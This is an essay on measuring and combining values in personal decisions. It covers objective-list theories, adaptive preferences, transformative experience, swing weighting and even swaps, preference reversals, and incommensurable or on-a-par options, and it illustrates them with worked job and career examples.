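Some philosophers think certain things benefit a person even if she would not want them when fully informed. Parfit called these views "objective list" theories. John Finnis, for example, listed life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion in 1980.

John Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass shows how the two approaches differ. The man earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting grass. Suppose he has tried other things and knows what they offer. If informed preferences determine what benefits him, an afternoon of counting is better for him than an afternoon with friends. According to Finnis's list, he lacks most of what makes a life go well.

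A list can explain why this life seems sad, and it doesn't depend on guesses about what anyone would want under ideal conditions. But it usually comes without weights, so we can't tell from it how much friendship would make up for less knowledge. It may also include goods that don't appeal to a person at all. Railton objected that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to him at all even when he was rational and fully informed.

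In calculating what someone values, a list of goods like Finnis's is most useful as a set of prompts. A man comparing two jobs may write down the salaries and commuting times but forget that one job would take him away from his friends. Seeing friendship on the list could remind him, and he could then decide how much it matters. But if he considers the list carefully and says he doesn't care about religion, counting religion as a benefit anyway would replace his values with Finnis's. This objection is weaker when a parent chooses for a baby, who has no settled preferences to override.

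### Preferences that adapt to what is available

The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, because they adjust to what a person can get. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, a calculation based on his preferences shows no loss when someone takes them away.

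Sen thought this made preferences and satisfaction unreliable guides to the condition of long-deprived people. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half the widowers but hardly any of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Medical findings gave no reason to think the widows were healthier. More likely, they had learned to expect little and complain little. The survey covered health, not preferences, but people who have stopped noticing an illness are unlikely to give up much to cure it.

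Information is not a complete remedy, because someone may already know what she lacks. Suppose the tenant who would have paid $60 a month for a garden can't find a flat with one. After ten years she says that gardens are a nuisance and that she wouldn't pay a cent for one. She may be protecting herself from disappointment, or she may have taken up swimming and lost interest in growing things, but her willingness to pay is zero in both cases.

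Elster separated these cases by how the preference came about. In sour grapes, it changes without the person noticing, because the change makes her situation more bearable. In what he called character planning, she deliberately learns to want what she can have. This distinction helps but doesn't settle every case. People come to love sports, cities and spouses without planning to, partly because those were the ones within reach, and it would be absurd to discount all of these attachments.

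The tenant's landlord could offer her a month's free use of a garden. If she spends every evening there, her old answer was probably sour grapes, but if she never uses it, her tastes have probably changed. When no such trial is possible, an adviser can at least record that she lacked the option when she formed the preference. He should not replace her zero with $60 without asking her, because people who have had few choices have reason to resent being told what they really want.

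### When the choice changes the yardstick

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that for some major decisions a person can't work out her own utilities in advance. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, with no way to change back. Her friends have all accepted and say it is wonderful, but that a human can't understand what it is like. Their enthusiasm is hard to interpret, because becoming vampires may have changed their tastes.

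Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. It teaches a person what it is like to love and care for a child of her own. She can't know this beforehand, so she can't assign a utility to it by imagining it. Having a child may also change what she cares about most. A woman who values quiet and travel may come to value life with her child more than either. The standard gamble doesn't help. She can say what chance of parenthood she would accept in place of a sure thing, but she would be comparing the sure thing with something she doesn't understand, using preferences that parenthood may change.

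Paul suggests choosing partly by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. That is a real reason, but it gives no basis for choosing between two unknown lives that would be equally new.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that decision theory can handle this ignorance. A woman who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent can treat that as one more uncertain fact. Suppose she assigns a utility of 50 to life without a child. From what she knows of herself and of similar people, she thinks there is a 70% chance that she would value life with a child at 70 and a 30% chance that she would value it at 10. The expected utility of having a child is then 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10 = 52, slightly more than 50.

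Pettigrew's reply seems right about ignorance. People make sensible decisions about unfamiliar food and medical treatment in this way, without knowing what the experience will be like. Paul objects that someone who relies on statistics about other people gives up the important role of her own point of view in the choice. But a woman who consults the evidence can still decide for herself how much weight to give it. However, the evidence is less helpful than it looks, because parents who say they are glad they had children are judging with the preferences that parenthood gave them.

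The change in values is harder to deal with. Suppose the woman now values life with a child at 30 and life without one at 50, but is sure that as a mother she would value them at 80 and 50. She should not have a child according to her present values, but she should according to her later ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Life without a child scores 50 however she weights her present and later selves. Life with a child scores 55 if she weights them equally, but only 45 if she gives her later self 30% of the weight.

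To average, she has to measure both selves' preferences on a common scale. The zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary, so she faces the same problem as someone comparing Alice with Bob. She must also choose the weights, and neither set of preferences determines them. The mother whose preferences would decide the result will exist only if she has the child. If she doesn't, no later self will be disappointed, so she has to decide whether to count the values of someone she may never become.

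## Combining several values: scales, weights and trade-offs

A woman choosing between jobs needs weights even if her values never change, because a job that is better in one respect is often worse in another. If one job pays more but is farther from home, she has to decide how much extra pay makes up for the longer commute. Decision analysts, who advise people and organisations on such choices, often use the additive value model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

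### The additive value model

The analyst starts by listing the attributes that matter to her, such as pay, commuting time and how interesting the work is. He has to avoid listing the same thing under two names, since "short commute" and "time at home in the evening" would count the same hour twice. For each attribute he makes a scale that runs from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. He then gives each attribute a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates for every option

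value = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The scores for the levels in between need not lie on a straight line. If pay runs from $52,000 to $60,000, he can ask her which salary would split that range into two equally big improvements. If she says $55,000, that salary scores 0.5, and the first $3,000 is worth as much to her as the next $5,000. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) describes a study in which analysts had project teams agree on whether each scale should be a straight line, a curve bending one way or the other, or an S-curve.

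Adding up the scores makes sense only if the attributes are independent in a particular way. Keeney and Raiffa's condition, called mutual preferential independence, concerns options that differ in some attributes and are alike in all the others. The way she ranks such options must not depend on the levels they share. (With only two attributes this is not enough, and the model needs a stricter condition on how her trade-offs at different levels fit together.)

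Suppose Thaler's friend is buying a bed as well as a quilt, and wants the quilt to match the bed's size, whether double or king. The additive model gives each quilt one score, whichever bed it goes on, so the double quilt would have to score both higher and lower than the king-size one. To avoid this, she can treat the bed and quilt as a single attribute and score the four combinations.

When someone is choosing between jobs, it is easier to miss that the trade-off between pay and commuting can depend on working hours, even if both jobs have the same hours. Suppose a mother has to collect her son from a nursery that closes at six. If both jobs finish at four, she might give up $5,000 a year to cut her commute from 60 minutes to 20. If both finish at half past five, she might give up $15,000, because the longer commute would get her to the nursery half an hour after it closes. The analyst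 could fix the model by replacing commute and hours with the time she reaches the nursery.

Some rules that don't look additive can be rewritten as sums. Anna and Ben, whose employer kept swapping their jobs, scored each job by multiplying the money by the days off. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding log(money) to log(days off) ranks the jobs in the same order. When no such transformation works, analysts can use more complicated models. Bouyssou and Pirlot review some of these in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, including ones that allow circular preferences, but they treat the additive model as the central one.

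### Two jobs and one pair of weights

Suppose job A pays $60,000 and has a 60-minute commute each way, while job B pays $52,000 and has a 20-minute commute. The woman choosing between them says pay and commute matter equally to her, so the analyst gives each a weight of 0.5. He still has to decide where each scale begins and ends.

He could set the ends of each scale at the worst and best levels the two jobs offer. Job A then scores 1 for pay and 0 for commute, job B scores 0 and 1, and they tie at 0.5. If he runs pay from nothing to $100,000 and the commute from 60 minutes to none, job A scores 0.6 and 0, averaging 0.30, while job B scores 0.52 and 0.67, averaging 0.59. If he runs pay from $50,000 to $60,000 and extends the commute scale to 240 minutes, job A wins.

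| Pay scale | Commute scale (minutes) | Job A | Job B | Implied value of a minute off the commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52,000 to $60,000 | 60 to 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $200 a year |
| $0 to $100,000 | 60 to 0 | 0.30 | 0.59 | $1,667 a year |
| $50,000 to $60,000 | 240 to 0 | 0.88 | 0.56 | $42 a year |

Her weights and the jobs are the same in every row. The reason the results differ is in the last column. Equal weights mean that going from the bottom to the top of the pay scale is worth as much as going from the bottom to the top of the commute scale. In the top row, $8,000 is therefore worth 40 minutes, or $200 a minute. If she works 225 days a year, a minute off each journey saves her 7.5 hours a year, so an hour of her time is worth about $27, $222 and $6 in the three rows. She never agreed to any of these figures. She said that pay and commute mattered equally, but she didn't say how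 much pay or how much commuting, and a weight has no meaning unless its range is specified.

### Swing weighting

Analysts deal with this by asking about the ranges directly. In swing weighting, a "swing" is a move from an attribute's worst level to its best among the options considered, and the swing weight measures how important that move is. The procedure has four steps.

1. The analyst describes an imaginary option with the worst level of every attribute. In *Multi-attribute Utility Functions*, a set of lecture slides, this is a red car that costs $17,000 and will last six years.
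2. He asks which attribute the person would most like to move to its best level, which she would move next, and so on.
3. He gives the swing she chose first a score of 100 and asks her to score each of the others against it. If another swing would be half as big an improvement, it gets 50.
4. He divides each score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

For the two jobs, the imaginary option pays $52,000 and has a 60-minute commute. Suppose the woman would rather cut the commute to 20 minutes than raise the pay to $60,000, so she scores the shorter commute at 100 and the raise at 80. The weights are then 100 ÷ 180 = 0.56 for the commute and 80 ÷ 180 = 0.44 for pay, so job B scores 0.56 and job A scores 0.44.

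She learns nothing new from this result. Cutting the imaginary job's commute to 20 minutes makes it job B, and raising its pay to $60,000 makes it job A, so the analyst has merely asked her which job she prefers. When two options differ in two ways, she has to choose between them before the analyst can calculate anything.

The method starts to help when she has more options or more attributes. Suppose job C pays $56,000 and has a 30-minute commute. On straight-line scales it scores 0.5 for pay and 0.75 for commute, so its total is 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.75 = 0.64. This is higher than the other two totals, and she has ranked all three jobs by comparing two improvements.

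The weights must change if the analyst changes the scales. Her answers imply that 40 minutes off the commute is worth $10,000 a year to her, or $250 a minute. If the pay scale runs from $0 to $100,000 and the commute scale from 60 minutes to none, the swing in pay is worth $100,000 and the swing in commute $15,000, so the weights become 0.87 and 0.13. Job C then scores 0.55, B 0.54 and A 0.52. The order is the same as before, but the scores are closer together because most of the pay scale covers salaries that nobody has offered her.

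### Even swaps

Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa later described a method that needs no weights. The person choosing changes one attribute of an option, then adjusts another until the option is exactly as good to her as it was before. She repeats this until the options differ in only one attribute.

She could compare the three jobs by adjusting their pay as if each had a 20-minute commute. She says she would give up $10,000 in pay to shorten job A's commute by 40 minutes, so job A is as good to her as a job that pays $50,000 with a 20-minute commute. She would give up $2,500 to shorten job C's commute by 10 minutes, so job C is as good to her as one that pays $53,500 with a 20-minute commute. Job B already has a 20-minute commute and pays $52,000. With the commutes equal, job C is the best by $1,500.

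This is a more careful version of Franklin's moral algebra. She has to say how many minutes and how many dollars, which makes it much harder to cancel a real loss against an imaginary gain. If one option is at least as good as another in every way and better in at least one, she can drop the worse one without any swaps.

The weakness of even swaps is that a person may declare two options equal and still prefer one when she chooses between them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes experiments he reported in 1975, in which people adjusted pairs of options until they were equally good. The pairs included baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, and typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session, the same people chose between the options they had matched. Their choices should have been close to random, but they tended to pick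 whichever option was better on the attribute they thought more important. The woman who matched job A with $50,000 and a short commute might likewise strongly prefer one of them if somebody offered her both.

### Weights that hardly move

Asking for weights without mentioning ranges is a problem because people mostly don't allow for the ranges on their own. Fischer compared ways of eliciting weights in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), using an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights as much as the ranges require and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the scores were 0.12 when people stated the importance of each attribute directly, 0.62 when they used swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. Von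 Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires.

People may have a good reason for keeping the same weights when the ranges change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, concluded that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise it when an experimenter changes the list of options. Somebody who says price is the most important thing about a car, for example, is probably thinking of car prices in general. In five of six experiments that Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron published in 1991, the ranges had no effect on the weights. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that nobody could relate to past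 experience, so people had only the ranges in front of them to go by.

Monat shows what can go wrong if an analyst applies that answer to a narrow range. In the example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive is easily the best in every other way, but when each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst car available to 10 for the best, its weighted score is 3 and the cheapest car's is 7. This implies that saving $200 matters more to the buyer than all the other differences combined. Monat calculates that the cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusted the weights as much as people did in Fischer's swing-weighting condition.

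His remedy is to leave the weights alone and change the scales. He asks the buyer to name an excellent price and a terrible price for such a car, such as $12,000 and $20,000, and runs the scale between them. A $200 difference then moves the score by only a quarter of a point out of 10. He tried both methods on 42 graduate students and staff, using three similar cars priced within $200 of each other. The best car came first for all 42 with the wider scales and for 41 with swing weighting. But six people ranked the cheapest car above the middle one with swing weighting, and none did with the wider scales. Two-thirds preferred giving weights without thinking about ranges.

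Monat counts the six as mistaken, which seems too strong. The middle car cost $100 more than the cheapest, got one more mile to the gallon and scored one point higher on style, so a thrifty buyer who didn't care about style might reasonably have kept the $100. Monat also chose cases in which he expected swing weighting to do badly. And the new scales depend on what people imagine; the prices they named as terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers give price the same weight but one has a scale four times as wide, a dollar counts for a quarter as much in that buyer's calculation, even though both might say they would pay the same amount for better fuel economy.

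### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Swing weights and even swaps both assume that a person has a rate at which she would trade one thing for another, and that a good question will reveal it. Experiments with gambles cast doubt on this. In Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, 173 male students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

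After about an hour of other work, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should want at least as much for it as for the long shot. Yet 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They rated their preferences just as strong when their prices contradicted their choices as when the two agreed, so they weren't choosing casually.

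If people had only been careless, many would also have reversed the other way, choosing the long shot but putting the higher price on the safe bet. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed, 42.5% of responses were the reversals they predicted and only 3.1% were the opposite kind. They tested a model in which choices and prices differed only because of random mistakes, but it could not account for these figures.

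Their explanation is that people naming a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. A nearly certain $4 needs almost no adjustment, whereas the $16 prize needs a great deal. People who are choosing have no such starting point and focus more on the odds. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found support for this in choices that involved no gambling. Asked to choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one. Reversals were also less common when the prizes were things like cinema passes or dinners (24%) than when they were money (41%), which fits the idea that people answering in dollars give too much weight to dollar amounts.

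The students in the first experiment had nothing at stake, so Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated it with real bets on a roulette wheel. The 14 students made each choice and named each price three times. Before the third round, they heard their earlier answers and could change them. Six still reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports the same experiment run on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets there, 87% of the people who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

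Economists took preference reversals seriously enough to try to get rid of them. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections to the earlier findings, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They designed experiments to deal with all 13 and still found plenty of reversals. In the 1990s, other economists eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A person comparing job offers gets far less practice.

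### Mistakes, or values made up on the spot

Slovic thinks people often construct their preferences while they answer questions, so different questions produce different preferences and none of the answers is the true one. He thinks the evidence fits this view better than the view that values are like body temperature, which a person has whether or not anyone measures it. On that second view, preference reversals are measurement errors, like the wrong readings from a bad thermometer, and the analyst needs better questions.

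A student in the roulette experiment shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. He chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600, but priced the safe bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, Lichtenstein shows him the consequences. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points, trades it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that back to her for 401. He ends up with no bet and has lost 149 points, and she can repeat the cycle. He sees the point at once and grants that he may change something. But he won't price the long shot below 400, because that isn't what it is worth to him, and he is sure he would be happier playing the safe bet.

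Part of this does look like a mistake. He explained the 550 as about a third of 1,600, which ignores the 25-in-36 chance of losing 150. With the losses included, the long shot pays 385 on average, and a man who likes a sure thing has little reason to ask for more than that. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how they could lose money. Most of them therefore seem to have accepted that something was wrong, though the other two kept all their answers.

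With a bet, though, anyone can work out the average winnings and compare a price with them, but no similar calculation exists for 40 minutes on a train. If the woman choosing a job says one day that they are worth $10,000 a year and another day $6,000, no calculation can show which answer was wrong, and quite likely she had no figure in mind before somebody asked. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and returned to their earlier levels within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. They take this as evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand. But people weren't making everything up, since their preferences returned to a baseline. The woman surely wanted more money and a shorter journey before she met the analyst, but she may not have had an exact rate of exchange between them.

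An analyst can still help by asking a person about the same trade-off in different ways, such as how much pay she would give up for a shorter commute and how much extra she would want for a longer one, and showing her the answers side by side when they disagree. He can ask again a week later. If she has to choose between jobs, he should probably trust her choices between imaginary jobs more than the prices she puts on commuting time, since prices may draw too much of her attention to the pay. Some people will refuse to put any price on certain things, and he shouldn't press them for a number just because the formula requires one.

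He can also work out how exact her answers need to be. Job C pays $4,000 less than job A and saves her 30 minutes each way, so she should prefer C to A if saving a minute each way is worth more than about $133 a year to her. Job C pays $4,000 more than job B and adds 10 minutes each way, so she should prefer C to B if that minute is worth less than $400. Her answers of $10,000 and $6,000 for 40 minutes come to $250 and $150 a minute. Job C is the best at either figure, so she can take it without finding out which one is right. If she had said $4,000 on one of those days, job A would have been the best on that answer, and the analyst would have to tell her that the choice depends on a question she has not yet settled.

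## When values have no common measure

The woman choosing between jobs could put a price on 40 minutes of commuting, even if she gave a different one each time. Suppose one of the jobs would also keep her from visiting her sick father during the week. If the analyst asks how much extra pay would make up for the missed visits, she may say she has no idea or refuse to answer. His formula requires a figure that may not exist.

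Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no common unit measures both. The idea comes from geometry, where the Pythagoreans found that no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, repeats the legend that the gods, or his fellow Pythagoreans, drowned the man who made this public. But the diagonal is still longer than the side, so two things can be comparable without having a common unit.

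Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. (Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable.) Chang stresses that we always compare options in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable as ways of living well, although one clearly offers more financial security.

Suppose a woman is offered a job that pays $8,000 more a year but would mean giving up visits to her father. If she is sure the visits matter more than the money but can't say how much more, an analyst can't combine the visits and the pay into one total. The woman can still turn the job down at once. She is stuck only if she can't rank the jobs at all.

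### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known example of two options that someone can't rank. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Raz argues that they aren't equally good either. He imagines a slightly better version of one career, such as the same legal job with $1,000 more in pay. Chang named this the small-improvement argument.

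1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The better-paid legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the original legal career and the musical one were equally good, anything better than the first would also be better than the second.
5. The better-paid legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3. So the two original careers are not equally good.
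6. The legal career is therefore neither better than the musical one, nor worse, nor equally good.

When two bags balance exactly on a pair of scales, adding a coin to one side tips them. Likewise, if the two careers were equally good, an extra $1,000 for one would make it the better option. It does not, so the careers were not equally good.

Step 4 relies on a form of transitivity. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that someone who accepts the first three steps could keep completeness and give up transitivity instead. The two original careers would then be equally good, and the better-paid legal job would be better than one of them but not the other. He thinks the argument by itself gives no reason to prefer giving up completeness or giving up transitivity. He also mentions a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter which suggests that most people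 would violate transitivity in such cases.

Raleigh's point seems right, but it doesn't help an analyst much. Numbers always put the careers in an order that is both complete and transitive. If the first three steps are true, no numbers can represent how good the careers are, whether one gives up completeness or transitivity. An analyst who still wants to use numbers for this has to reject one of those steps.

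### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Donald Regan argues that a rational person who cannot rank a career in law against one in music should conclude only that she is uncertain which is better. That is surely part of the truth, since a student of 20 doesn't know whether she will enjoy the law or ever get a place in an orchestra. But she might still be unable to rank the two careers even if she could foresee both in full detail, and it is hard to say what further fact she would be missing.

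John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better" may have no sharp boundary either, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument depends on the principle, roughly, that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better.

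Several philosophers, including Gustafsson (2013), have found counterexamples to this principle, so Broome's stronger claim is doubtful. Gustafsson still thinks the small-improvement argument fails, because some of the comparisons in it might be indeterminate. He rejects Nicolas Espinoza's related objection that the mere possibility of indeterminacy defeats the argument.

Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang argues that a small difference in one respect can't make two very different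 things incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a series of steps that each seem harmless can still take us from a clear comparison to a failed one. Similarly, pulling out one hair never seems to make a man bald, but pulling out all of them does. Parity does describe a familiar experience, though, since people who can't choose between careers in law and music seldom feel that the two are incomparable in the way a number and a colour are.

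### Choosing from a partial ranking

An analyst can allow for all three views by using a range of weights instead of a single one. If the chooser doesn't know the right weight, the range covers the weights that might be right. If "better" is vague, it covers the weights that fit the different ways of making the word precise. For parity, Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that two options are on a par when it would be reasonable to prefer either, so the range covers the weights a reasonable person could use.

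As an illustration with invented scores, suppose the student rates each career out of 10 for security and for music, but can say only that security should get between 40% and 60% of the weight.

| Career | Security | Music | Total at 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Better-paid lawyer | 8.2 | 2 | 4.48 | 5.1 | 5.72 |
| Clarinettist | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
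| Music teacher | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Selling instruments | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

As in Raz's example, the better-paid legal job beats the other legal job at every weight, but neither beats the clarinet career at every weight. The analyst has to compare the careers at each weight separately, because the ranges of the two legal jobs' totals overlap (4.4 to 5.6 and 4.48 to 5.72) even though the better-paid job has the higher total at any given weight.

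She can now rule out any option that is worse than another at every weight, which removes selling instruments and the lower-paid legal job. Sen calls this approach maximization. It requires her to choose an option that is not worse than any alternative, whereas optimization requires one that is at least as good as every alternative, and she may have no such option.

Teaching music survives the test because it beats the legal jobs at a weight of 40% and the clarinet at 60%. But it doesn't come first at any weight. If one of the weights is correct and she doesn't know which, she can still be sure that teaching isn't the best career. If "better" is vague, then however she makes the word precise, some other career is better. But if the careers are on a par, neither law nor the clarinet is better than teaching, and she may reasonably choose it. So which careers stay on her list can depend on which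 of these views is right.

A range of weights also helps with a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare described in 2010. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the student becomes a lawyer or a clarinettist. Ticket X makes her a lawyer on heads and a clarinettist on tails, and ticket Y does the reverse. Ticket X also comes with $1,000 whichever way the coin lands. On heads, X would make her a slightly richer lawyer and Y a clarinettist. On tails, X would make her a slightly richer clarinettist and Y a lawyer. X is therefore not better in either case, yet Hare thinks she should take it. Using a range of weights leads to the same choice, because both tickets give her the same chance of each career and the $1,000 raises X's average value at every weight.

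The student may choose any option that remains on the list. Chang believes that if two options were truly incomparable, nothing could justify choosing one over the other, which is partly why it matters to her that hard cases are cases of parity. Raz replies that good reasons for each option are enough to justify choosing either. His view seems more sensible for the student, who has two good careers open to her, since nobody could fairly accuse her of choosing badly.

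### The money pump

Someone who chooses this way may seem open to exploitation. Suppose the student has become a clarinettist. She is offered a legal job slightly worse than the one she turned down, and since it is not worse than her present career, she may take it. Then an orchestra slightly worse than her first offers her a place, and she may take that too. Finally, the first orchestra offers to take her back if she pays $500 towards the cost of rehiring her. She prefers it to the second orchestra, so she pays, and she is back where she started with $500 less.

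A person with circular preferences would want to make all of these swaps. The student merely has no objection to the first two, so she can refuse either without acting against her preferences. She is safe if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. This rule lets her move to the legal job but not from there to the second orchestra.

Broome similarly thinks that someone who chooses law over a musical career also chooses it over any worse musical career. She can change her mind, as long as she disowns her earlier decision. Nien-hê Hsieh adds that a career succeeds only if a person sticks with it, so the reasons for becoming a clarinettist are also reasons against constantly switching. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it.

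These answers work, but they mean that what the student should do depends on the options she has turned down as well as the ones she has now. A calculation that scores only her present options leaves this out, so she needs to keep a record of her past choices.

### When one value always wins

A person may also be unable to name a rate because she thinks no amount of one thing could make up for any loss of another. The philosopher James Griffin calls this trumping. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. He also describes a weaker relation called discontinuity, in which enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. Chang illustrates both with the use of one's limbs and the pleasure of chocolate. If the use of one's limbs trumps the pleasure of chocolate, even the use of a little finger is worth more than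 any amount of chocolate. If the two are only discontinuous, the use of a finger might be worth less than a great deal of chocolate, but the use of a leg would not be.

A weighted sum can express discontinuity, where no amount of one good outweighs a given amount of another. Suppose the total pleasure a person can get from chocolate levels off at 1,000 points, and the use of a leg is worth 5,000. No amount of chocolate would outweigh the use of the leg.

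A sum of points can't represent one value trumping another. If the leg is worth 5,000 points and each chocolate bar always adds one, then 5,001 bars outweigh the leg, and raising the leg to a million points only raises the number of bars needed. Letting the pleasure from additional bars level off doesn't help either, because even the smallest risk to the leg must outweigh any amount of chocolate. A one-in-a-million chance of losing the leg subtracts only 0.005 points on average, which is less than a single bar adds. Giving the leg infinite weight prevents any amount of chocolate from outweighing it, but then a tiny risk to the leg counts as just as bad as its certain loss, since both are infinitely bad.

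Instead of adding, the chooser could compare the options on the trumping value first and use the other only to break ties. But almost everything she does slightly affects her chance of injury, so ties would be rare, and she could never cross a busy road to save a dollar, which people do. Chang makes a similar point about saving lives. A hospital doctor who could work 20 hours a day but works 16 and has a decent dinner will save fewer patients, but she has not misjudged what a life is worth.

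So discontinuity is the much more believable of the two. A person who says that nothing could outweigh her health probably means that nothing could outweigh a serious loss of it. The analyst can ask her how serious the loss would have to be, and rule out options that would cause such a loss before adding up the costs and benefits of the rest.

### Friends and money

Raz doubts that money and companionship can be measured on one scale. He imagines someone offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month, an offer most people would find insulting. Raz does not think they would be insulted because companionship is worth more than money, since that would make anyone who chose money over companionship unreasonable. In his view, "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". A man who would name his price for a month without his wife shows that he is incapable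 of that kind of companionship, though he has not miscalculated and his life may be good in other ways.

This account explains why asking for a price can do harm, but it less clearly establishes incomparability. If money and friendship were incomparable, neither would be better, and it shouldn't matter which one a person started with. Chang observes that people who would never sell a friendship would gladly give up money for one if they could. She calls this "emphatic comparability" because friendship ranks higher than money, at least for sums below some limit. Raz's view also depends on social convention. Nobody thinks sailors have sold their marriages when they accept pay for work that keeps them from their families for months.

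So people seem to refuse mainly a certain kind of transaction. The woman with the ill father might be insulted if her employer offered her $200 for each visit she missed, and still reasonably choose a better-paid job in another city. An analyst can help her compare the two jobs as a whole without asking what each visit is worth.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people value goods in different ways, not only in different amounts. A woman admires a painting, enjoys a holiday and loves her child. If the values of her child and her holiday differed only in amount, her feelings about losing each should also differ only in amount.

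Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods often serves no purpose, and that in those cases the claim that one is better is neither true nor false. Ranking every work of art would be foolish and boring. On a free Sunday afternoon, it makes sense to follow a whim. Someone who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes to her mother and her friend, not which is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes must compare such goods, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing any one property. A museum that can afford only one of two paintings has to choose between them, even if a complete ranking would be tedious.

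In *The Assumptions of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Holland (1995) explains why a price in particular offends people. They accept prices for things that are easy to replace, such as bags of sugar. If someone values an ancient forest partly because nothing could replace it, a price leaves out that part of its value, because it implies that something else could take the forest's place. A figure in hours would have the same problem.

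Hansson offers a partial defence of such figures. When an analyst assigns a sum of money to a human life, the sum is the most that society pays, or ought to pay, to save a life. It is not a price, because nobody can pay it to buy the right to kill. This answers the objection that the figure puts lives up for sale, but not Holland's objection, since the people whom the money saves do not replace those who die.

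### Duties and rights entered as costs

A calculation can also list a broken promise or a violated right among the costs. Suppose the woman has promised to drive her father to the hospital on Friday, and her employer offers her $200 to work instead. If she counts breaking the promise as a $150 cost, then by this calculation she should break it. If she raises the cost to $1,000, she should break it for $1,001. Whatever finite figure she chooses, her employer could pay her enough to break the promise. An infinite figure prevents this, but if she has also promised to collect her son at the same hour, breaking either promise has an infinite cost, and she can't compare the two.

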